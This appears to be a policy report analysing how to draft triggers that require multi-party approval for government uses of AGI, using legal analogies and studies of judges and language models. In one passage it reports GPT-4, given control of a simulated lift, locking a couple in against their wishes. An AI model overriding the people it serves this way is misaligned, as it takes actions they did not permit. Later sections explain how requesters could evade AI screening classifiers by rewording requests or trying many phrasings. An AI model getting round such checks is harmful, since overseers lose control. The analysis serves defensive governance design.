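For everything else, European regulators agreed in 2017 on nine warning signs, such as combining datasets, scoring people and using new technology, and advised that two signs usually make an assessment necessary. Counting signs is a compromise between "either" and "both". Suppose each sign appears in 30 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of harmless ones, independently of the others. Requiring one sign would catch 96 per cent of the dangerous projects and 37 per cent of the harmless ones. Requiring two would catch 80 per cent and 7 per cent. Requiring the second sign therefore removes four fifths of the false alarms but loses only a sixth of the dangerous projects that one sign would catch, a much better trade-off than a strict "both" test offers.

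Under Article 36, an organisation must consult the regulator before it starts if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The regulator is independent of the government by law and can forbid the processing. This comes closer to outside approval than anything in OMB's memo, though the organisation itself writes the assessment that determines whether it has to consult the regulator. The regulation does not cover national security, and a separate directive covers the police.

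The Commission has proposed replacing the national lists with common European ones, which would stop organisations from benefiting from differences between regulators. As of 1 July 2026, the package of amendments containing this change still had to go through the legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### A standard with exclusions: American environmental review

Since 1970 American agencies have had to prepare a detailed statement before any major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Writing one for every minor action, such as a roof repair, would be impractical, so each agency keeps a list of categorical exclusions, types of action that normally have no significant effect. If an action is not excluded and its effects are uncertain, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment. It then either issues a finding of no significant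 impact or decides to prepare the full statement.

In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the system, estimated that agencies applied about 100,000 exclusions a year and completed about 10,000 assessments and 176 full statements, so roughly one action in 600 received a full statement. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, the council found, and the law would have been unworkable without the exclusions.

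Under a standard with exclusions, somebody has to review a use of AGI that nobody foresaw, because it fits no exclusion, whereas a list trigger would let it go ahead without approval. Drafters may also find it easier to name harmless requests, such as translating a leaflet or planning bus routes, than to imagine every dangerous one.

Exclusions can still go badly wrong. In 2009 the agency responsible for offshore drilling used one to approve BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out the following year, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before drilling in very deep water became common. An exclusion for "drafting documents" could become outdated in the same way but much faster, if systems that once corrected grammar became able to plan a purge. Exclusions for AGI should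 therefore expire whenever the state adopts a substantially more capable system.

Environmental law tries to limit such errors with an exception for "extraordinary circumstances". An agency must check whether a normally harmless action might have significant effects this time, such as disturbing an endangered species' habitat. For AGI, the equivalent circumstances might be an approaching election, a named political target or access to a new database. Translation would normally be excluded, but translating an opposition leader's intercepted letters would not be.

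The agency that wants to act makes all these classifications, so the main check has been lawsuits by outsiders. The Supreme Court weakened that check in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had found too little in the agency's review about the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices reversed that decision unanimously, though three gave different reasons. The majority held that courts must defer substantially to agencies and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects.

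In April of the same year, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. The Interior Department also announced emergency procedures for energy projects, under which an assessment would take about 14 days and a full statement about 28. Faster reviews may be good policy for pipelines, but they show how much a government can change how an effect standard is applied without amending the statute, which still refers to actions "significantly affecting" the environment.

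The court's limit on indirect effects would suit an AGI trigger badly, because AGI misuse usually does harm through somebody's later decision, as when police use a list of donors that a ministry compiled for research. Lawsuits would also be a weak check on secret requests. The approvers could sample excluded requests instead, but they would learn little from a small sample. If they checked 1,000 at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate was below about 0.3 per cent. At 24 million requests a day, that could mean up to about 72,000 mistakes a day.

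### General words at the end of a list

Another way to cover forgotten cases is to end the list with general words, which lawyers call a residual clause. The Armed Career Criminal Act had one in its definition of a violent felony. In 2015 a person convicted of illegally possessing a gun faced at most ten years in prison, but at least fifteen if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, as well as any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

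Samuel Johnson received a fifteen-year sentence partly because of an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the residual clause as too vague and left the named crimes in place. Judges applying the clause could not consider what an offender had actually done. They had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that risk was serious enough, with only four dissimilar kinds of crime for comparison. The court had tried four times between 2007 and 2011 to explain the clause, but lower courts remained confused. In those cases it decided that attempted burglary and fleeing the police by car counted, but drunk driving and failing to report to prison did not.

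The justices noted that many laws ask whether a person's real conduct created a "substantial risk", and they saw no general problem with those laws. A residual clause for AGI would avoid the main defect if classifiers applied it to the actual request, with its data, targets and timing. The defect would return if they had to decide whether "political strategy" was dangerous in the ordinary case, because a category that covers both a draft speech and a plan to postpone an election has no ordinary case.

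Even a valid residual clause may cover less than its words suggest. Courts often apply *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind") and read general words after a list as covering only things like those listed. In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that drunk driving is dangerous but excluded it from a residual clause because it was not purposeful, violent and aggressive like the named crimes. *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the attack on the Capitol, concerned a law that punished anyone who tampers with records or "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. The court limited the quoted words to interfering with records, testimony and other things used in the proceeding.

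A trigger that named surveillance, autonomous weapons and domestic troop deployments, "or any other use with comparable effect", would be open to the same treatment. A government lawyer would argue that all three named uses involve watching or coercing people, and that advice on postponing an election involves neither. Drafters can reduce this risk by putting the standard first and the examples after it, as OMB and the GDPR do, and by stating that the examples do not limit the standard.

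### Vagueness when the government is the one restrained

The rule against vague laws comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which protects people from losing life, liberty or property without fair warning. The rule also prevents police and prosecutors from inventing the law as they go. A ministry that must seek approval for an AGI request does not lose life, liberty or property. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court held that American states are not "persons" whom the due process clause protects, and a federal department would have an even weaker claim. The *Johnson* decision would therefore be a poor argument against a vague approval trigger that only delayed the government's own requests.

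But individuals facing the criminal penalties that O'Keefe proposes could argue that a phrase like "significant political effect" gave them no fair warning. His requirement that violations be wilful would help to answer this, since people who knew that a use needed approval could hardly claim they had no warning. A simpler solution is to use the broad standard to decide which requests need approval, but to apply criminal penalties only to clear acts, such as running a listed use without a vote, disobeying an approver's notice or falsifying a log.

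Vagueness could leave a limit on government with little effect, even though it would not make the limit invalid. If nobody outside the government has the right to sue, officials will interpret the limit for themselves. Even if outsiders can sue, judges may defer to the government, especially on national security.

### When one requester can avoid both tests

The 12 per cent figure for an "either" test assumed that the list and the standard err independently. They may not, because both tests may rely on the same description of the request, written by the person who wants it approved. For example, a ministry that calls a search for dissidents "research on service use" keeps it off the list and also makes its political effect look small.

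If the list misses 30 per cent of dangerous requests and the standard misses 40 per cent, the shares missed by "either" and by "both" always add up to 70. In the worst case for "either", every dangerous request that gets past the list also gets past the standard. "Either" then misses 30 per cent, the same as the list alone. "Both" misses 40 per cent, which is better than the original 58 but still worse than "either".

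Those limits hold only while each test keeps its own error rate, and a skilled requester can raise both rates. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous requests come from people who have studied the tests and always get past them, while the other requests meet the original error rates. "Either" now misses 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.12) = 29.6 per cent, up from 12 per cent. These people are also likely to be the ones planning something serious.

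Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each rewording of a dangerous request has an independent 12 per cent chance of avoiding both tests, someone who tries ten versions has a 72 per cent chance of success, unless the panel sees every draft once one meets a test. OPM's memo on hiring is a slower, open form of this, in which an agency studies the wording of a standard and tells everyone else which arrangements fall outside it. The memo breaks no rule, and such clear advice helps honest officials, but a ministry with bad intentions could use the same method.

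The best remedy is to base each test on different evidence. The list could rely on the system's logs and the scale threshold on the approvers' meters, while the people forecasting effects could see the system's output as well as the ministry's description. A requester would then have to change the project itself to avoid all three tests, which is harder than rewording the description and may make the project less dangerous.

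Drafters can also add a random draw as a test, which no requester can study. If the panel reviewed 2 per cent of the requests that touched sensitive data but met no other test, a project that needed 50 such requests would have a 64 per cent chance of being reviewed at least once. The approvers would have to make the draw themselves, after each request was final and before the system carried it out.

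## How consistently people and AI systems apply rules and standards

An approval trigger catches a dangerous request only if whoever classifies the request applies the wording as its drafters intended. Researchers have measured how judges, law students and language models apply legal rules and standards, and how often they disagree. None of these studies tested approval triggers for AGI, so their results apply only by analogy.

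### Judges deciding under a rule or a standard

American courts have two ways to decide which state's law governs an accident that involves several states. An older rule, *lex loci delicti*, applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while the modern standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. They randomly varied whether each judge had to apply the rule or the standard, which result the law favoured, and which party was more sympathetic.

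They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that its effect was larger under the rule than under the standard. But the experiment could have detected only a very large difference, because only about 15 judges faced each combination of legal test and favoured result. If judges were otherwise evenly split, the law's effect would have to be roughly 50 percentage points larger under the rule to stand out clearly from chance.

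Spamann and Klerman (2023) later wrote in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* that the rule may constrain judges more than the standard, but that decisions were less predictable than they expected even under seemingly clear rules. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard also tended to decide as the old rule would have required. Similarly, an official applying a standard of "significant political effect" to AGI uses might instead count the people affected, and would then miss a search for compromising material on only nine judges.

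The official's written reasons might not reveal the shortcut. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

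Klerman and Spamann found no such sympathy effect in their accident case, perhaps because a driver arouses weaker feelings than an alleged war criminal. Both samples were small, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Auditors could easily miss the bias if they only read a classifier's reasons. They would learn more by giving several classifiers the same AGI request and changing only the name of the ministry or the targeted party.

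### Arguments, time pressure and sympathy with the rule

A ministry that wants to avoid multi-party approval will probably submit arguments along with its facts. In *For the Sake of Argument*, Sheppard and Moshirnia (2013) tested how arguments affect people applying a rule or a standard. They asked 217 law students and recent graduates whether to grant asylum to a man who had applied almost 14 months after his visa expired. Some participants had to apply a fixed deadline, which he had missed, while others had to apply a requirement that he file within a "reasonable time". Some participants in each group also read five arguments for each side.

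The researchers tried to make the decision matter to the participants. Those whose written reasons convinced a colleague entered a draw for $300, and the winner's decision would also determine whether $75 went to an organisation that supported immigration or one that criticised current immigration policy. Every participant also decided the case once without any law, which showed their personal preference.

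The arguments made a difference only under the fixed deadline, where participants who read them were less likely to apply the deadline as written and more likely to choose the outcome they preferred. The two sides' arguments were evenly matched, so they seem mainly to have given participants excuses for doing this. Under the "reasonable time" standard, participants hardly needed excuses, since the wording already left them room. The groups were unequal in size, and one group's data on how strongly participants held their first opinion were missing, so the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Still, the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to show only the facts to the person who checks a request against a list or a threshold, and to leave the ministry's arguments for the panel that votes on the merits.

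Time pressure may make people follow a rule's wording more closely or less closely. Drawing on Sheppard's earlier experiment, *Judging Under Pressure* (2012), Sheppard and Moshirnia argue that getting round a clear rule takes effort, so a judge who is short of time sometimes gives in and follows it. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, found the opposite. In six experiments, 293 law students and 2,180 online workers judged whether somebody had broken a written rule. Participants departed from the literal wording more when they had to answer quickly, and less when the researchers made them wait.

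The two findings may be compatible, because Sheppard and Moshirnia's participants had to write a convincing justification and Flanagan's only had to give a rating. If that explains the difference, hurried officials will tend to follow a list when they must justify every departure from it, and will go by instinct when they only have to tick a box.

People's instinctive judgments about whether someone broke a rule depend partly on whether they approve of the rule. In one of the six experiments, 127 law students in Ireland considered rules such as a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. Some read that a king had introduced the limit to improve road safety, and others that he had introduced it to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The wording of the rules had the largest effect on the students' answers. But on a seven-point scale, they rated the violation about 2 points higher when the conduct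 defeated a good purpose, and only 0.35 points higher when it defeated a bad one, an increase that could be chance. Officials who regard multi-party approval as an obstruction would probably find fewer violations than officials who fear a coup, even if both used the same list. A state could reduce this problem by having people with different political loyalties classify the same sensitive request, and by giving them time to think.

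In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, a review of theory, Korobkin (2000) names two other biases that may affect rules and standards differently. Self-serving bias leads people to interpret a situation in their own favour, which is another reason not to let a ministry classify its own requests. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once it has happened. An auditor who knows that a request ended in scandal will tend to think that its "significant" effect was obvious from the start, but the number of records it searched will look the same whether or not the auditor knows about the scandal.

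None of these experiments measured how vague wording affects whether the officials who make requests comply. A judge's decision about another person's asylum claim is weak evidence of whether a civil servant, unsure what "significant political effect" means, would apply for approval or go ahead without it.

### A language model in the judge's seat

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The model behaved much as the law professors had expected the judges to.

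Eric Posner described further results in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In a choice-of-law case, human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. This is good evidence that a model can apply a settled legal test to a page of agreed facts. But models have been trained on many published decisions about accidents, and no comparable body of decisions exists for AGI approval triggers.

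Posner doubts that models will replace judges. He noted that law students, like models, apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. Spamann and Klöhn's judges had the same fault, but in one respect it is easier to investigate in a model, because auditors can run the same request thousands of times and change one fact each time, which would be impractical with a judge.

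Posner wants a human to decide close calls "so we can argue about it". *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects more broadly that the fluency of AI-written text is misleading and that legitimate legal interpretation requires more than putting suitable words on a page. A higher accuracy score would not answer this objection. The objection also applies when a model only screens requests and refers some to people. If the model classifies a request as harmless, that classification is final, because the system carries out the request and perhaps nobody ever looks at it.

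### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how wording affects AI classification. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, a list of principles for training the model. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

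For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that required the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. These figures can make disagreement look greater than it is, because a single dissenter is enough to count. If the models' answers were independent, half of all conversations would show some disagreement even if each model gave the less common answer only 13 per cent of the time. For 85 per cent of conversations to show disagreement, each model would have to give the less common answer about 32 per cent of the time, which is serious disagreement over a yes-or-no question.

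Much of the disagreement probably arose because the rules do not specify when they apply. If somebody asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, a strict reader could say that the answer breaks a rule because it shows no desire to benefit humanity, while another reader would call the rule irrelevant. An approval trigger should therefore specify how to classify requests unrelated to its subject.

On average, all five models preferred broad readings based on a rule's purpose to narrow ones based on its text, though the pattern varied from rule to rule. Separately, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift, together with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in, then later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good.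 A broad reading of an AGI list would send more requests to the panel, which is usually the safer mistake. But a broad reading of the list's exceptions would let more requests skip the panel, so drafters should tell classifiers to read exceptions narrowly.

Instructions on how to interpret rules can help models apply them more consistently. A study by He and colleagues tested 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that caused the most disagreement among the models. Disagreement was generally at or near its highest when the models received no method. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

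### Small changes of wording

He and colleagues then rewrote five rules, chosen because different methods of interpretation led to different answers. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each conversation 12 times, using a different method each time. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that brought the 12 answers closer together. They measured disagreement by entropy:

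D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the 12 judgements that gave answer y. If all 12 agree, D is 0. If they split six against six, D is 1, and if they split 11 against one, D is about 0.41. The researchers tested the new wordings on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting:

| What the original rule required of a response | What the revised rule required | Average D before | Average D after |
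|---|---|---|---|
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "respect" privacy, property and similar rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
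| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

For the first rule, the average fell from the equivalent of one dissenter per conversation to about one per twelve conversations. Three of the revisions replaced a duty to support something with a ban on harming it or supporting its opposite. For example, a soup recipe clearly does not condone torture, but whether it "opposes" torture is debatable. This is a reason to prefer triggers that describe an identifiable act, such as "combines location records with political membership", over those that describe an aim, such as "protects democratic life".

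The revised rules did not always mean the same as the originals. For example, a chatbot that stays neutral about torture breaks the original rule but arguably satisfies the revised one. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. However, He and colleagues warn that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. Ordinary chatbot conversations are also an easy test, because few users are trying to hide something as serious as a coup.

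### How Anthropic divides rules from judgement

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's 2023 constitution with one that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Claude's new constitution*, the announcement, argued that a model needs to understand the reasons behind its instructions to use good judgement in unforeseen situations, and that people or models can apply specific rules too rigidly. Anthropic kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases because rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise safety, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

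Anthropic thus uses judgement for everyday requests and firm rules for a few extreme ones. Kaplow's break-even test would suggest the reverse, but it leaves out the harm a single mistake can do, which is what worries Anthropic. For an AGI trigger, Anthropic's reasoning is more persuasive wherever drafters can already name the danger. An entry for "placing soldiers under the direct command of an AI system" might apply once in 20 years and save less time than it took to write, but the state would still want every classifier to give the same answer when it did apply.

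Firm rules still need interpretation. One in Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and Claude has to judge what counts as illegitimate. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a government could not assume that a version built specially for it would follow it.

### Stable answers can be wrong

A model can answer very consistently and still be wrong. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave advice 158,388 times on whether to break a contract when a better offer was available and the other party could be fully compensated. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time, so both were highly consistent but gave almost opposite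 advice.

Both models date from 2025, and they were giving advice about contracts rather than classifying requests. But if two models differed as much on when approval is required, a state could change which requests needed it by switching suppliers, without amending the law. The approvers should therefore have a say in which model screens requests, and should test any replacement on past cases before adopting it.

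Researchers sometimes use the average human decision as a benchmark when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every language model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study treats this as a sign that models are closer to any plausible correct sentence, but that doesn't always follow. Suppose three judges impose sentences of two, four and six years, and a model imposes three and a half. The model is half a year from the judges' average, but if the correct sentence is six years, it is off by two and a half years, while the judges are off by two on average. A model that imitates typical officials will also repeat any mistake that most of them make.

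Agreement is even less informative when dangerous requests are rare. If two classifiers each flag 1 per cent of requests at random, they will agree on 98 per cent of all requests, because each leaves most requests unflagged. They will both flag the same request only once in 10,000. Classifiers could also agree perfectly on a useless trigger. If it required approval only for uses "certain to end democracy", every classifier would let almost everything through.

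A state would learn more by planting test requests whose correct classification it knows. Testers could write a harmless study of waiting times and a disguised search for dissidents, mix them with real requests, and count how often the classifier caught the disguised search and how often it released the harmless study. They should report the two rates separately, because a single accuracy figure would mostly reflect the harmless requests.

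Another option is to run several models and send a request to a person whenever the models disagree. This would not catch mistakes that all the models share, and it works only if disagreement is rare. At 24 million requests a day, disagreement on half of them would send 12 million to human reviewers. Disagreement on 0.1 per cent would send them 24,000. If each took ten minutes, reviewing them would take 500 people working eight-hour days.

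### When the requester can rephrase

He and colleagues changed the wording of rules while keeping the conversations the same. A dishonest ministry would instead change its request to get around fixed rules, and none of these experiments let a requester revise a request after seeing how the judge classified it.

Repeated attempts can defeat even a very reliable classifier, just as they can defeat a combined trigger. If the classifier flags 97 of every 100 possible wordings of a dangerous request, a requester who tries 50 wordings chosen at random has a 78 per cent chance that at least one will avoid the need for approval. Consistency can even help the requester, because a wording that gets past the classifier once will probably do so again.

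The screening system could guard against misleading wording by rephrasing each request 100 ways, classifying every version and following the majority. If 97 per cent of wordings lead to a flag, the majority will almost always be right, even if the ministry happens to have found a wording that escapes. This would not help if the ministry's description left out an important fact, because all 100 versions would leave it out too. A determined requester might also find a description whose close variants all escape. The system should therefore write its versions from logged facts, such as the databases a project will open, as well as from the ministry's text.

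The model in Posner and Saran's study was strongly influenced by precedent but not by a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant. A ministry that wants to avoid needing approval might therefore do better to cite 20 earlier projects that needed none, and describe its own in the same terms, than to tell a moving story about the people its project would help. The approvers could prevent this by choosing the precedents themselves and including past requests that the panel refused.

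## One set of AGI requests tested under each design

A list, a threshold and an effect standard can produce three different results for the same project, even when a ministry describes it honestly. Eight invented requests show where the results differ, and some closely resemble what governments did in 2025 and 2026.

### Four model triggers

Each trigger below applies to a whole project, with linked requests over twelve months counted together. An official outside the requesting ministry classifies the project before the system starts work and sends doubtful cases to the panel.

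Under the list, a use needs approval if the system will (a) plan, direct or carry out the use of force against people; (b) search or combine records about people in the country, unless a court has authorised a search for a named person; or (c) help to run an election or persuade people how to vote in one. Under the threshold, a use needs approval if it will (a) read the records of more than 1 million people, or send messages to that many; (b) commit more than $1 billion of public money; or (c) use more than 10^23 FLOP. Under the effect standard, a use needs approval if, compared with leaving things as they are, there is at least a 1 per cent chance that it will significantly change who holds political power, or how well courts, elections, the press or the opposition can restrain those who hold it. Under the combination, a use needs approval if it is on the list, or if any approver judges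 that it meets the effect standard. The approvers must make that judgement for every project above the threshold, and for any smaller one that screening software refers to them.

### Where the triggers disagree

The second column of the table assumes that the purpose of approval is to stop somebody using AGI to gain or entrench political power.

| Request | Should the panel vote on it? | List | Threshold | Effect standard | Combination |
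|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored messages to 10 million voters in praise of a tax bill | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| A fraud search that joins 6 million people's tax records to their phone locations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice to a leader on dismissing the head of the electoral commission | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing suppliers for a $40 billion energy purchase | No | No | Yes | No | No, after a check |
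| A disease simulation that uses 10^24 FLOP and an imaginary population | No | No | Yes | No | No, after a check |
| Evacuating 2 million people from a flood, with phone locations to find those left behind | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software that lets one officer command 500 police drones carrying tear gas | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| A plan to merge courts and reassign their judges | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

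The list, the threshold and the effect standard each clearly catch two of the five dangerous requests that the panel should see, and each catches a different pair. The list also stops the evacuation, the threshold stops all three harmless projects, and the effect standard stops none of the harmless projects. The combination catches all five if at least one approver expects the messages to have a political effect, but it also stops the evacuation.

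These scores don't measure how often each design would err in practice, because the eight requests are ones the designs were likely to disagree on. The scores also depend on the second column. Someone who wanted the panel to prevent corruption as well would have it vote on the energy purchase, and the threshold would then score better. An "unclear" result sends a project to the panel only if the classifier detects the uncertainty.

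An error comes from a trigger's wording if drafters could fix it by writing a better trigger of the same type, without causing another error as bad. Otherwise, it comes from the type of trigger.

### Errors that better wording would fix

The list's entry on elections covers helping to run an election, but it is debatable whether that includes dismissing the person who runs it. The drafters could add "or appoint, dismiss or discipline anyone who runs elections". Governments rarely do any of these things, so the panel would receive few extra harmless requests.

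The threshold misses the drones because it measures the wrong quantities. Five hundred drones might cost $20 million, use little compute and film far fewer than a million people. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. A limit of 20 drones per officer, which would still be a scale threshold, would send this request to the panel. It is unclear whether the effect standard covers the drones, because the ministry can call them routine policing. The tighter version given earlier, which covers any use that puts soldiers or police under the control of fewer people, would settle the question.

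The list stops the evacuation only because rescuers want to use phone locations. A disaster exception would solve this if it applied to a marked area, ended after 72 hours and barred the police from using the data for anything else. Without those limits, a government could issue a flood warning to find out who attended a protest.

The fraud search closely resembles a British case that exposes a fault in all four triggers. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax agency, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, some of whom move abroad without telling it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the Home Office matched airline data against claimants' records and reported people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. After a pilot in 2024, a board co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury approved wider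 use.

HMRC then dropped its main safeguard, a check of payroll records for signs that the person still worked in Britain. It had to rely on temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them. HMRC also extended the search from one year back to five. From August 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each family's payments immediately. Some people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home by way of Ireland, so the data showed no return. The auditors estimate that 38 per cent of the matches investigated were confirmed as ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot.

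The board had approved one version of the search, but HMRC ran another and had no duty to tell the board. The four model triggers would allow the same thing, since none requires a new vote when a project changes. O'Keefe suggests that an approval should specify which changes an agency may make, such as better interfaces and cybersecurity, and forbid new and riskier uses. HMRC's change fits neither description, because it removed a safeguard without changing the use. A trigger should therefore require a new vote whenever a project drops a check, adds data or widens its targets.

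Drafters also have to decide what counts as an AI system. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the child benefit search as AI because it flagged people automatically. The auditors describe the search as data matching followed by staff enquiries. If a trigger covered only general-purpose AI, a ministry could have AGI write a simple matching program and then run it without approval. The trigger should therefore also cover software that AGI writes for later use.

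Finally, the four triggers depend on somebody classifying each request before it runs. The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses ELITE, an app built by the software company Palantir, to find people to deport. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law required for the app. An AGI system could enforce the required order better than a statute does by refusing to open a database until it receives a signed classification.

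### Errors that come from the type of trigger

Any limit on people, money or compute low enough to catch the plan to postpone an election or the advice about the electoral commission would also catch nearly everything else. The court plan might move 300 judges, fewer people than a school timetable affects. False alarms are just as hard to remove. If the drafters raised the spending limit above $40 billion to let the energy purchase through, it would hardly ever apply. They could exempt energy by name, but that would mean writing a list.

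The list misses the court plan because it has no entry for courts. Adding one would solve this case, but the next plan might concern the central bank, the state broadcaster or the national auditor. Some uses don't fit any obvious category. Hale (2026) writes in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have encouraged staff to draft these reports with AI. This is ordinary office work, so the model list and the threshold would both let it through. But Congress relies on such reports to supervise the department, and a system that consistently played down bad news would weaken that supervision. An effect standard would at least require somebody to consider that risk.

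The list has a different problem with the tax messages. In July 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, emailed its mailing list to celebrate the passage of a tax and spending bill. Axios' *That Social Security email about the "big, beautiful bill," explained* (2025) called it unusual for the agency to send such an overtly political message. The agency's own version, *Social Security Applauds Passage of Legislation Providing Historic Tax Relief for Seniors* (2025), promised that nearly 90 per cent of recipients would no longer pay federal income tax on their benefits. Gleckman's *Correcting the Social Security Administration About The Big Budget Bill* says that the email reached tens of millions of people and that its main claims were untrue.

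Nobody has reported that the agency used AI for this. An AGI system could have written a different version for every recipient, and the model list would have allowed it, because the email did not ask anyone to vote and the next national election was 16 months away. If the drafters extended the entry to "messages on political questions", it would cover most of what a government publishes. The effect standard is not much better here, because someone would have to forecast how many readers would still remember the email when they voted. To apply the threshold, they would only need to know how many people were on the mailing list.

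The effect standard misses the fraud search because the likely political harm comes from later uses of the data. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports that in 2025 the US tax agency (IRS) was building a system to automatically send taxpayers' home addresses to the Department of Homeland Security for use in deportations. People had given those addresses to pay their taxes, and an official forecasting the effects of an ordinary tax search would have had little reason to think of deportation.

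Such transfers become easier as agencies pool their work. In August 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) opened a National Fraud Detection Center, where the FBI, IRS criminal investigators and many inspectors general use "shared technology" to generate criminal leads. The list works better here than a forecast because its surveillance entry applies to the first search and every later one, whoever runs them.

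But the same entry also covers a lot of routine work. Bracken (2026) reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* that the IRS is piloting an AI agent to help staff with "rote" tasks after someone has flagged a possible fraud case. If the tool searches taxpayers' files, the model list would require a vote on it. This would be tolerable only if one vote covered the whole deployment, rather than a separate vote for every case.

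### The workload at a million requests a day

Suppose a state's AGI system receives 1 million requests a day, almost all of them harmless. Some governments may already be near this volume with ordinary chatbots. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, became available to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). It had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and about half a million people are "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). If each power user made two requests a day, the Pentagon alone would reach 1 million.

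The workload then depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier sends to the approvers. The figures below are illustrative and assume that three approvers each spend ten minutes on every request, so each false alarm takes half a person-hour.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests sent to approvers each day | Person-hours a day | Approvers needed, at eight hours a day |
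|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 250 | About 31 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | About 313 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3,125 |

A state could easily employ 31 approvers and probably manage 313. But 3,125 would be as many people as a small ministry employs, and it would be hard to keep them all independent. At the 24 million requests a day estimated earlier for a million copies of the system, even the lowest rate would require 750 approvers.

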